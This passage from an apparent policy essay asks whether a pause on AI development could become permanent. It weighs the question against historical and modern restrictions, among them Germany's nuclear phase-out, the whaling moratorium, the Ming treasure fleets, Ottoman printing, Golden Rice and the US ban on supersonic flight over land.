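| Human germline editing in the United States | December 2015 | One budget year at a time | Congress has repeatedly renewed it |

Barnett gives Germany as an example of a short pause that became permanent. *After Fukushima*, a history from Germany's nuclear waste safety office (BASE), describes how, three days after the accident in Japan, the government suspended the seven oldest reactors for a three-month safety review. An eighth was already offline. The next day, Chancellor Angela Merkel said the plants might not restart, Nicola (2011) reported in *Germany to shut down seven reactors*.

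The review was fairly reassuring. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*, experts reported in May that German plants seemed better prepared than Fukushima for flooding and power failures. Two weeks later, an ethics commission concluded that people's perception of the risks had changed, though the risks themselves might not have. It recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and parliament agreed by a large majority on June 30. None of the eight reactors ran again, so if the criterion for ending the moratorium was a good result in the safety review, meeting it made no difference.

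But Germany had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives, by an average of 12 years according to the German broadcaster DW, and the extension became law only in December 2010. Five states led by opposition parties were challenging it in court before the accident. The moratorium suspended this three-month-old extension, and the law that followed largely restored the earlier phase-out. Germany is therefore weaker evidence than Barnett suggests for the claim that a brief precaution can become a ban by itself.

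Later events are more worrying. Energy prices surged after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Europe cut its use of Russian gas, yet Germany delayed its last reactor closures only from the end of that year to April 2023. By June 2026 all the reactors were at some stage of decommissioning, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The former managers say that a restart is technically feasible and that enough expertise survives, partly because plants of German design still run abroad. They cite a report, written with a pro-nuclear group, which concludes that up to 14 reactors could return. But parliament would have to change the law, dismantling would have to stop, and the managers concede that the plants' operators have no interest in a restart under present rules. New small reactors offer little help for now, as experts in the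 economy ministry reportedly doubt that they are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026).

Spain may show that a planned closure is easier to reverse than a completed one. Like Germany, it planned to shut its nuclear plants, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity in 2024. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that parties that favor nuclear power won Spain's general election in late November 2026, though energy was not the main issue. A new Spanish government could cancel the plan, whereas Germany would have to rebuild its plants.

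The whaling moratorium's official purpose was scientific. The International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to assess whale stocks and consider new limits by 1990. Its scientists then developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but declined to use it until members agreed on an inspection system, which they never did. By then many members objected to killing whales at all, however healthy the stocks. Changing the catch limits takes a three-quarters majority, and in 2018 Japan's proposal to reopen commercial whaling lost 41 to 27. Japan left the commission the next year. Norway had resumed hunting in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Anyone who wanted to whale commercially had to do so outside the moratorium, because there was no realistic prospect of ending it.

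Gain-of-function research changes viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, so scientists can learn how outbreaks might begin. After several accidents in government laboratories in 2014, the Obama administration stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS. Three years later, health officials introduced a procedure for reviewing risky projects one by one and lifted the pause. The COVID-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, made the research far more controversial. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy, but they missed his 120-day deadline.

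Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that later generations inherit. Since December 2015, a clause in the yearly law that funds the Food and Drug Administration has barred the agency from considering applications for trials that would create embryos with such changes. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it each year, which it has kept doing. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee put it back within weeks. The expiry date made lawmakers reconsider the ban, but few had any reason to let it lapse. Scientists have asked for longer pauses. In 2019, after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins, a group of prominent researchers proposed a worldwide moratorium of about five years, and in 2025 three organizations in the field called for ten.

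### Why only one of the four ended

The gain-of-function pause was the easiest to lift. The executive branch had imposed it and could end it without a vote in Congress. Officials had a replacement ready, so they could lift the pause without giving up control. The affected scientists wanted to resume work, and few other people were paying attention. Because the executive could act quickly, a later president could also easily start a new pause.

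The other three needed a legislature or a large majority of countries to act. Substitutes also made the restrictions easier to live with, and few voters felt the loss strongly enough to demand a change. Germany could burn coal and gas and build wind farms, most people had stopped using whale products, and many couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited.

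Whether a moratorium ends also depends on the objection behind it. Scientists can judge whether a particular experiment is safe enough, and they ended another voluntary pause, on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, after agreeing on safety rules. But they can't use data to settle whether it is wrong to kill whales or to choose a child's genes. In Germany, many people had opposed nuclear power for decades, so a favorable safety review was never likely to satisfy them.

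Four cases chosen partly because they are well known can't reliably show how often temporary restrictions become permanent. People probably remember lasting bans better than short pauses that ended quietly. The oldest case is also only about forty years old. It would be reasonable to conclude that an AI pause could easily run decades beyond its planned end, but these cases provide almost no evidence about whether one could last the many centuries that would make it comparable to extinction.

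### Whether AI would be different

AI has far more commercial support than whaling or germline editing ever had. Some of the world's richest companies would gain from ending a pause, and more than a billion people use their products. When the American government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the models were available again in less than three weeks.

Those users might be weaker allies than their number suggests. Most proposals would let them keep their current models and only prevent better ones, and people seldom campaign for a product they have never seen. A law that withdrew existing AI would provoke much more resistance. Even painful costs do not guarantee a reversal, as Germany showed in 2022. The companies' influence could also fade during a long pause if they invested elsewhere, and those selling approved models might come to like the protection from new competitors.

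Military rivalry probably does more to keep restrictions from becoming permanent. None of the four moratoria stopped a great power from building something that it thought could decide a war. If one government suspected another of secretly training a more powerful AI, it might abandon the pause at once, and the pause would end in the kind of race that its supporters wanted to prevent. Governments might also exempt their own armed forces. Bostrom warns that this would push AI work toward destructive uses and away from public scrutiny. Military laboratories could then keep advancing while the public lived under a lasting ban, and patients might see few of the benefits.

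Public opinion could help end a pause or prolong it. People also fear AI for reasons that no safety test addresses, such as losing their jobs or seeing machines take over human roles. If a pause began as a response to misaligned AI and its supporters came to object to advanced AI as such, the pause could persist, as the whaling moratorium has.

How a pause begins affects how likely it is to end. Bostrom expects the least trouble from a leading developer that slows down to take extra precautions, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long, especially if it results from a political campaign that stigmatizes superintelligence rather than from officials' technical judgment. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Yudkowsky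 and Soares propose such a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually.

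## Societies that gave up technologies before the industrial age

The oldest of these moratoria has lasted only about forty years, so people asking whether a restriction could last for centuries often turn to earlier history. They usually cite four cases: the end of China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, Japan's retreat from firearms in the 1600s, the Ottoman Empire's late start in printing, and the loss of complex tools in Tasmania. China is the only case in which rulers clearly decided to stop. Japan's rulers restricted guns, but peace also reduced the need for them. Historians disagree about whether the Ottomans banned printing, and the loss of tools in Tasmania does not seem to have been a decision.

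### The Ming treasure fleets

Between 1405 and 1433, Admiral Zheng He led seven Chinese fleets through Southeast Asia and the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. According to Education About Asia's *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014), a typical voyage had over 300 vessels and 28,000 people, and the biggest ships were more than 400 feet long. Some historians doubt that wooden ships of that length could have crossed an ocean.

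The Ming court stopped the voyages three times. In 1421, lightning set fire to new palace halls in Beijing. The Yongle emperor took this as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. They attacked the cost of the voyages, and he suspended them. He revived them in 1424, a few months before he died, but his son cancelled them again. His grandson sent out one last fleet in 1431. When he died in 1435, the new emperor was eight, and officials ran the government. They disbanded the seagoing troops, broke up or converted ships, and cut production of export goods.

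A textbook from Macmillan gives the usual explanation for the end of the Ming treasure voyages, that officials complained about high costs and modest returns. A newer explanation is that the voyages made money, but the emperor controlled it. His eunuchs equipped the fleets from treasuries he shared with the government, then kept the proceeds under his control, while the officials still had to pay for roads, irrigation and disaster relief. In 1436 the officials gave the emperor a fixed income and took back control of the rest of the budget. If this explanation is right, they objected to the emperor's spending power rather than to ships themselves.

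The officials also made their decision hard to reverse. Later emperors tried to revive the voyages, but they no longer had a fleet to send, and officials resisted each attempt. After 1474 the government broke up the remaining large ships for lumber, and no Chinese emperor sent out such a fleet again.

Chinese seafaring continued after the state voyages ended. An older ban on private overseas trade had helped protect the court's monopoly, but smugglers took over much of the trade, often with help from local officials. Coastal provinces kept pressing for looser rules, and in 1567 the court legalized private overseas trade. China had given up a government program, a much smaller loss than giving up ocean travel.

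### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The Japanese case became famous through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (1979), Japan's firearms were arguably better than Europe's by the late 1500s, yet the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years. Perrin thought this proved that a society can reverse a technology, and that "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". The historian Watt (1979), reviewing the book in *a giant step back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved this.

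Historians of Japan have since rejected this story. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) explains that the "sword hunt" of 1588 mostly aimed to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Villagers kept their guns, mainly for hunting and for protecting crops from boar and deer. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the local warriors had 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868.

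But gun-making did decline. The shoguns limited production to approved workshops and required permission for orders. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made nearly 3,900 guns in 1653, but by about 1700 they were making at most a few hundred a year. Design also stagnated. The Japanese knew of flintlocks by 1643 but kept using the older matchlocks, which use a burning cord to fire.

It is hard to tell how much of this the restrictions caused. Japan had no major war for two centuries after 1638, and a lord without enemies had little reason to pay for better guns. Yet the controls on weapons, along with other limits on the lords' power, may have helped keep the peace.

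Foreign pressure ended the stagnation. American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country by itself and had to let regional lords rearm, and some of those lords helped overthrow it in 1868. The shoguns had good reason to fear relaxing the controls, and such a fear can keep a restriction in place after its original purpose is gone.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

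Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Germany by about 1450, but the first press for books in Ottoman Turkish opened in Istanbul only in 1727. Its founder was İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam. The traditional explanation for the delay is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, calls the story that the sultans banned printing a rumor and traces it to early modern Europe. The historian Blair (2023), in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*, recounts how Schwartz traced it. The earliest known source is a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, a priest who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Schwartz found only two decrees about printing, and neither banned it. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who imported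 printed books in Arabic, and the other, from 1727, allowed Müteferrika to print.

The details of the supposed ban are also suspicious. According to Leber's *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, Bayezid received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence in 1483, the year Thevet says he banned printed books. Ten years later, Jewish exiles from Spain opened a press in Istanbul.

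Other researchers think there was a real restriction, at least on printing in Arabic script. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, accept that nobody has found the edict but point to the wording of the 1727 decree, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and never hidden again. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, also concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form. The decree's wording is weak evidence, though, because Müteferrika reproduced the decree in his first book to promote his press.

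Coşgel and colleagues explain why a sultan might block a technology that would make his empire richer. Religious scholars encouraged people to accept his rule and pay their taxes, and cheap printed books could have weakened the scholars' authority. Suppose the economy produces 100 units and the sultan collects 10 percent. If printing raises output to 120 but makes people less obedient, so that he collects only 8 percent, his revenue falls from 10 units to 9.6. Guns increased his power over his subjects, so he had reason to adopt them, and the Ottomans did so quickly.

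Ottoman presses printed few books even after the sultan allowed printing in 1727, which suggests that a ban had not been the main obstacle. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts 24 titles and about 13,000 copies from Istanbul's Ottoman Turkish presses between 1727 and 1800. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles and at least 15 million copies by 1500, within about fifty years of Gutenberg's invention. Ayalon suggests that Muslim readers had little use for mass printing because their culture valued recitation and teaching in person, and Leber thinks imports could meet what demand there was. But religious books were the best sellers in other communities, and the 1727 license excluded works on Islamic law and theology, so sales may have been low partly because Müteferrika was not allowed to print such works.

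An old theory also blames religious scholars and professional copyists. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that scholars checked the text of Müteferrika's books and that scholars and calligraphers later helped to run the imperial press. This makes fierce opposition from these groups less plausible, although their predecessors in earlier centuries might still have opposed an unapproved press.

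Printing on a large scale began in the Ottoman Empire only in the nineteenth century. Whatever its cause, the delay may have done lasting harm. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* presents evidence that it held back education in the parts of Central and Eastern Europe that the Ottomans had ruled.

### How Tasmania may have lost its tools

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded, with about two dozen kinds of item. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older sites, but both largely disappear from the record between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

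In a 2004 paper, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, each new generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or insight, and the more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. If *N* people learn from one another, average skill changes in each generation by

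−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β measures how much copies vary. Average skill rises only if *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577). For a skill with α/β equal to 7, that is about 600 people, and for a harder one with α/β equal to 9, it is about 4,500. A population of 4,000, a common estimate for Tasmania before colonization, would keep improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one. Before the seas rose, Tasmanians could learn from a much larger population.

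Critics question both the model and the history. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived, and that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and seabirds provided more fat. Some of the tools they supposedly lost may have been mainland inventions that never reached them. Studies of other societies are divided. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more complex fishing tools, but in 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded that the evidence as a whole does not show that population size drives technological complexity.

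Tasmania's isolation ended when British colonists settled there in 1803. Violence and disease killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians within a few decades, though their descendants still live on the island.

Tasmania is the only one of the four cases that lasted for thousands of years, so it is the closest to what Bostrom means by permanent stagnation. But no authority restricted the tools, so the case offers no evidence about how governments behave. At most it suggests that a small community can lose a skill unintentionally. Engineers under an AI ban would have written records and working computers to learn from, so they should find it much easier to recover what they had lost.

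### How rival states undo a ban

The historians Joel Mokyr (*A Culture of Growth*, 2016) and Walter Scheidel (*Escape from Rome*, 2019) argue that Europe's division into many states helped make it the first region to industrialize. A ruler or church could suppress an idea in one country but not in the country next door. After the Inquisition forbade Galileo to publish, a printer in the Dutch city of Leiden brought out his last great book in 1638. Portugal turned Columbus down, so he went to Spain. Coşgel and colleagues add that European rulers found printing harder to suppress because printers could move to another state. A ruler who banned something useful also risked losing trade or wars to neighbors who had it.

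Scheidel emphasizes that no one reunited Europe after Rome fell, while a single empire ruled China for much of its history. When officials in Beijing ended the treasure voyages, Zheng He's captains had no other Chinese court to offer their services to.

Suppose any one ruler has an 80 percent chance of rejecting a new technology. An emperor who controls the whole region will probably stop it. If ten rulers decide separately, the chance that all of them reject it is only about 11 percent, and one acceptance may be enough to put pressure on the rest. This advantage of divided rule shrinks if the rulers share a religion or copy one another, since they are then likely to make the same mistake.

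The main objection is that political division was common but rarely led to industrialization. India was divided for long periods without industrializing first, and wars between rival states destroyed wealth and killed skilled people. Mokyr accepts that division alone was not enough, and thinks Europe also needed a community of scholars who exchanged letters and books across borders, so that people in every state could read about ideas developed in one.

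The Ottoman Empire competed with European powers for centuries and kept up with their guns, but it faced less pressure to print. Rivals quickly punish a state that lacks a decisive weapon, whereas the harm from having fewer books builds up slowly and is hard to trace. Rivalry is therefore more likely to break a ban on AI if governments see AI mainly as a source of military power than if they see it as a way to cure diseases.

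### What a worldwide restriction would lack

Of the three cases that involved governments, only Japan's clearly ended because of outside pressure, and that pressure took two centuries to arrive. A worldwide AI ban would face no outside power like Commodore Perry's United States, assuming that a global regime could suppress every rival. People living under the ban would also have no foreign example of what they were missing, such as the two and a half centuries of European printing that Müteferrika could point to.

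That is a reason to worry more about a global ban than a national one, but a global ban could still end. China's ban on private trade gave way mainly to pressure from its own merchants, smugglers and coastal officials, groups that would also exist under a global ban.

Like the modern moratoria, these four cases are too few and too famous to show how often restrictions last. Restrictions that soon failed are less well known. The scribes' guild of Paris, for example, delayed the printing press for only 20 years, according to Coşgel and colleagues. Two of the four stories are also at least partly wrong, since the Japanese never gave up their guns and the sultans may never have banned printing.

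## Modern technologies held back by law, treaty or public opposition

Records from the past sixty years are good enough to show what was lost because of a restriction and what other problems the technology had at the time. Historians can seldom establish this for Ming shipyards or Ottoman printing presses. Five modern cases help show how much a restriction can do by itself: American nuclear power, supersonic flight over land, Golden Rice, spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and psychedelic medicine.

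### American nuclear power

Utilities in the United States stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the 1970s because the plants had become too expensive, although no federal law ever banned nuclear power. People still argue about how much of the expense came from safety rules.

The number of federal regulatory guides for reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff cited in Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Regulators added requirements as they learned new ways reactors could fail. For example, nobody had considered earthquakes in designing a nuclear plant until a utility proposed one near California's San Andreas fault. Analysts at the Cato Institute point to a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as a sign that at least some of the new standards were justified.

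Many of the rules for nuclear plants also applied to those already under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work and redo it. The minimum time needed to build a plant doubled from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to more changes, and regulators kept tightening the rules long after new orders had largely stopped. In 2009, Westinghouse had to redesign a reactor's containment building to withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after it applied for design approval.

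A 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, summarized in Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, is often cited in this dispute. It covers construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much faster in the United States than elsewhere, and in South Korea they fell. The paper concludes that nothing about nuclear technology makes it grow more expensive, but it doesn't estimate what share of the American increase came from safety rules.

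Its data are also disputed. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering and her co-authors of cherry-picking and object to their use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Interest accumulates while a plant stands unfinished, so a rule that delays construction costs more than overnight figures show.

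In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that each time total American nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a new plant rose by 115 percent. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72 percent of the increase from 1976 to 1987. For one part of the plant, the containment building, they estimated that safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on the site caused about 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017.

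The Institute for Progress applies that 30 percent to whole plants, but the figure from Eash-Gates and colleagues covers only the containment building, whose modelled direct costs made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total. The figure may be too low even for that building, because engineers also redesigned it partly for safety, and redesign is a separate category in the study.

An older estimate, from 1980, covers whole plants in the years when the rules grew fastest. By that estimate, regulation raised costs by 176 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s, nearly tripling them. By the Institute for Progress's figures, plants begun ten years apart differed in cost by a factor of nine. The periods don't quite match, but if regulation tripled the cost, something else must have tripled it again. The research group AI Impacts, where Heninger did his case study of nuclear power, attributes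 a tenfold increase to safety oversight. That would account for the entire rise, and the construction studies don't support it.

The halt had many other causes. A 1980 survey found that workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, mostly because of poor management. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. Safety rules were probably the largest single cause, but it is hard to show that they caused most of the halt.

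The halt caused deaths because utilities burned more coal. According to a widely used 2007 estimate for Europe, coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with one would prevent roughly 200 deaths a year at that rate, and fewer where coal plants have good filters. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide since 1971. Economists have estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out, which the 2011 moratorium restarted, caused about 1,100 deaths a year.

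Estimates of what was lost by not building more nuclear reactors vary widely. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at 1,000 to 10,000 lives and $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the countries that held back. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) shows that costs were falling and construction was accelerating until the late 1960s. The published version calculates that more nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths if those trends had continued. This is best read as an upper limit, since few technologies keep up their early rate of improvement for half a century.

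New construction has slowly returned. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the expected price. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its model of radiation risk, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In March 2026 the commission allowed the company TerraPower to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming. Older plants kept running and still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, so the country never lost the technology. But many of the suppliers and skilled builders were lost, which is one reason Vogtle was so expensive.

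### Supersonic flight over land

Since 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration has barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorization. Aircraft flying that fast produce shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud crack. In 1964 the government tested the public's tolerance by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. Maharishi traces the ban to public opinion surveys (*U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026).

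The FAA chose a speed limit because it was the simplest way to prevent sonic booms, not because it wanted to ban speed itself. The agency's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that in 1973 researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms. Officials acknowledged even then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and they created the special authorizations partly so that someone could demonstrate it.

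Replacing the ban with a noise limit took decades. The FAA asked for information about future supersonic aircraft in 1986 and proposed a rule on their takeoff and landing noise in 1990. It withdrew the proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research. The agency was under little pressure to hurry because no company was about to sell such an aircraft. But the ban gave companies little reason to develop one, since it closed the most valuable American routes, and this helped prolong the lack of knowledge that had justified the ban.

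Nobody has a good estimate of how much travellers lost because of this. The FAA calculates that its new rule would save companies and the agency $2.4 million, all of it in processing flight authorizations, but it doesn't estimate the value of faster travel.

Supersonic travel also had problems that the ban didn't cause. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the rule. The British and French Concorde entered service and could legally fly between New York and London because the route crosses an ocean. It burned so much fuel that only two airlines operated it regularly, and they retired it in 2003. Maharishi's report on the planned repeal mentions jets that could fly from New York to London in three hours, but Concorde made that trip in about three and a half hours for decades under the ban. A manufacturer that could also have sold aircraft for flights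 between New York and Los Angeles might have found enough customers to improve on Concorde, though this is speculation.

In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land. The repeal was due by December 3 of that year, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The agency missed the deadline and announced a proposal on June 30, 2026. The proposal would let an aircraft fly faster than sound if its boom put no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure on the ground. One way to meet this limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound, at an altitude where the air bends the shock waves upward before they reach the ground.

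The House of Representatives passed a bill in March that would force the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The 1973 rule was still in force in August, when the public comment period closed. The president wanted the ban gone but could not remove it in a year, even though it was only an agency rule, few people defended it, and the agency now calls it outdated.

### Golden Rice

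Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain people eat. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer reported adding genes that make the grain produce it too, which turns the grain yellow. They hoped the new rice would help poor families who eat little else. The World Health Organization has long estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

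Developers of genetically modified crops need permits in each country for field trials, planting and sale as food. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the permits for Golden Rice, and in 2013 protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines. No country let farmers grow the rice commercially until the Philippines did in 2021.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They used an option-value model, in which a government may reasonably put off a decision it can't reverse until the expected benefits exceed the costs by a wide margin. For so long a delay to make sense in this model, the perceived costs of approval had to be at least $199 million a year. They treated this figure as a measure of the opposition's power, since they knew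 of no physical harm on that scale.

Their estimate assumes that farmers could have planted Golden Rice from the early 2000s, which is optimistic. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much better one arrived only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was breeding the crop, reported that its leading variety yielded less than the rice local farmers preferred, so breeders had to switch to another variety. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that technical problems like these explained the delay better than the protests did. They also pointed out that vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children had fallen by more than half between 2003 and 2008 without Golden Rice.

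By about 2017 breeders had a version of Golden Rice with normal yields, so technical problems no longer explain the delay since then. Regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States soon judged it safe to eat, and Philippine farmers harvested their first substantial crop in 2022. In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit after farmers' groups and Greenpeace sued. The judges cited a lack of scientific consensus about the rice's effects and stopped commercial planting until its developers submitted proof of its safety. The ruling left no country in which farmers could legally grow Golden Rice for sale.

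The court's condition resembles the criterion for lifting an AI pause, which Matthew Barnett expects would keep the pause in force. Regulators in several countries had already found the rice safe, but the judges could still ask for more proof.

### Project Orion and the 1963 test ban

From 1958 to 1965, American physicists worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft that would eject nuclear bombs behind it and be pushed forward by the blasts. A heavy steel plate with shock absorbers would take the force of each explosion. The company General Atomic ran the project, and the physicist Freeman Dyson was among the designers. In 1959 the team flew a small model about a hundred metres into the air using ordinary explosives.

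Orion's attraction was speed. To change its velocity by Δ*v*, a rocket must start e^(Δ*v*/*u*) times as heavy as it finishes, where *u* is the speed of its exhaust. The exhaust of a chemical rocket reaches about 4.5 kilometres per second, so a fast voyage with a total velocity change of 20 kilometres per second would require a starting weight about 85 times the final weight. The designers expected Orion's exhaust to travel at tens of kilometres per second. At 30 kilometres per second, the ship would have to start only about twice as heavy as it finished, so it could carry large crews and plenty of cargo. Some of the team hoped to visit Saturn by 1970.

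In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Their main aims were to slow the arms race and end the radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which was turning up in milk and children's teeth. But the treaty also bans "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. American negotiators had wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions but gave it up to get an agreement. The treaty therefore outlawed spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions, although hardly anyone had demanded that.

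Funding ended two years later. In his article *Death of a Project*, Dyson blamed the treaty's supporters, the Defense Department, NASA and scientists in general. NASA had already chosen chemical rockets to reach the Moon, and the Air Force could not explain why it needed a ship the size of a large building. Engineers had not shown that the plate would survive hundreds of nuclear blasts or that the ship could launch without spreading fallout. The treaty would have kept a finished Orion from flying, but the project might well have ended without it.

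The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ruled out Project Orion, an American plan for a spaceship propelled by nuclear explosions. Nobody can measure what was lost, because nobody knows whether the ship would have worked. The American government spent only about $10 million on it. No country has revived the idea beyond paper studies, so the restriction has held for more than sixty years. France and China never joined the treaty, but France stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1974 and China did in 1980.

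### Psychedelic medicine after 1970

In the 1950s and early 1960s, psychiatrists gave LSD and similar drugs to tens of thousands of patients with alcoholism, depression, anxiety and other conditions. The drugs then spread to the public. In response, the United States in 1970 put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", in Schedule I, its strictest class of controlled drugs. A 1971 United Nations convention asked governments to limit their use to scientific and "very limited medical purposes".

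Both laws still allowed research but made it slow, expensive and bad for a scientist's reputation. The last large American program, in Maryland, stopped treating patients in about 1976. Human studies resumed in the United States in 1990, when the psychiatrist Rick Strassman got permission to give the drug DMT to volunteers. Trials in patients became common only after 2006, when Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a careful study of psilocybin in healthy people.

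The historian Matthew Oram argues that psychedelic therapy was failing before the ban. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, Congress required companies to prove that new medicines worked, which in practice meant controlled trials. Such trials work poorly for psychedelics because patients can easily tell whether they have received LSD or a placebo, and because the therapy depends on conversation and surroundings as well as the drug. Several controlled trials in the 1960s found little lasting benefit. LSD's manufacturer, Sandoz, stopped supplying it to researchers in the mid-1960s.

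Researchers have faced the same difficulty since the field revived, which supports Oram's explanation. In August 2024 the Food and Drug Administration declined to approve MDMA, a related drug, for post-traumatic stress disorder, partly because most participants had guessed which treatment they were getting. In June 2025 Compass Pathways reported that one dose of psilocybin reduced depression by 3.6 points more than a placebo on a scale that runs to 60, a real but modest effect. Until researchers know how well the drugs work, they can't say how many patients the lost decades harmed. The law probably turned a decline in research into a near-total stop and kept a new generation of researchers from trying better methods.

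### What wider surveys can and can't show

Researchers interested in AI have looked for more examples, and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. Maas argues in *Paths Untaken*, a 2022 essay in Verfassungsblog, that restraint is more common than people think, even for technologies that once looked inevitable. Most of the 30 to 40 countries that considered or started a nuclear weapons program gave it up. Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. In England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

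Some cases on the list are doubtful, and Maas says that many need more work. The list includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but historians of Japan now reject the claim that there was such a ban. It also includes the early electric car, which the essay suggests lost out partly because drivers found petrol engines more masculine. One reader objected that batteries were much worse than petrol engines until recently.

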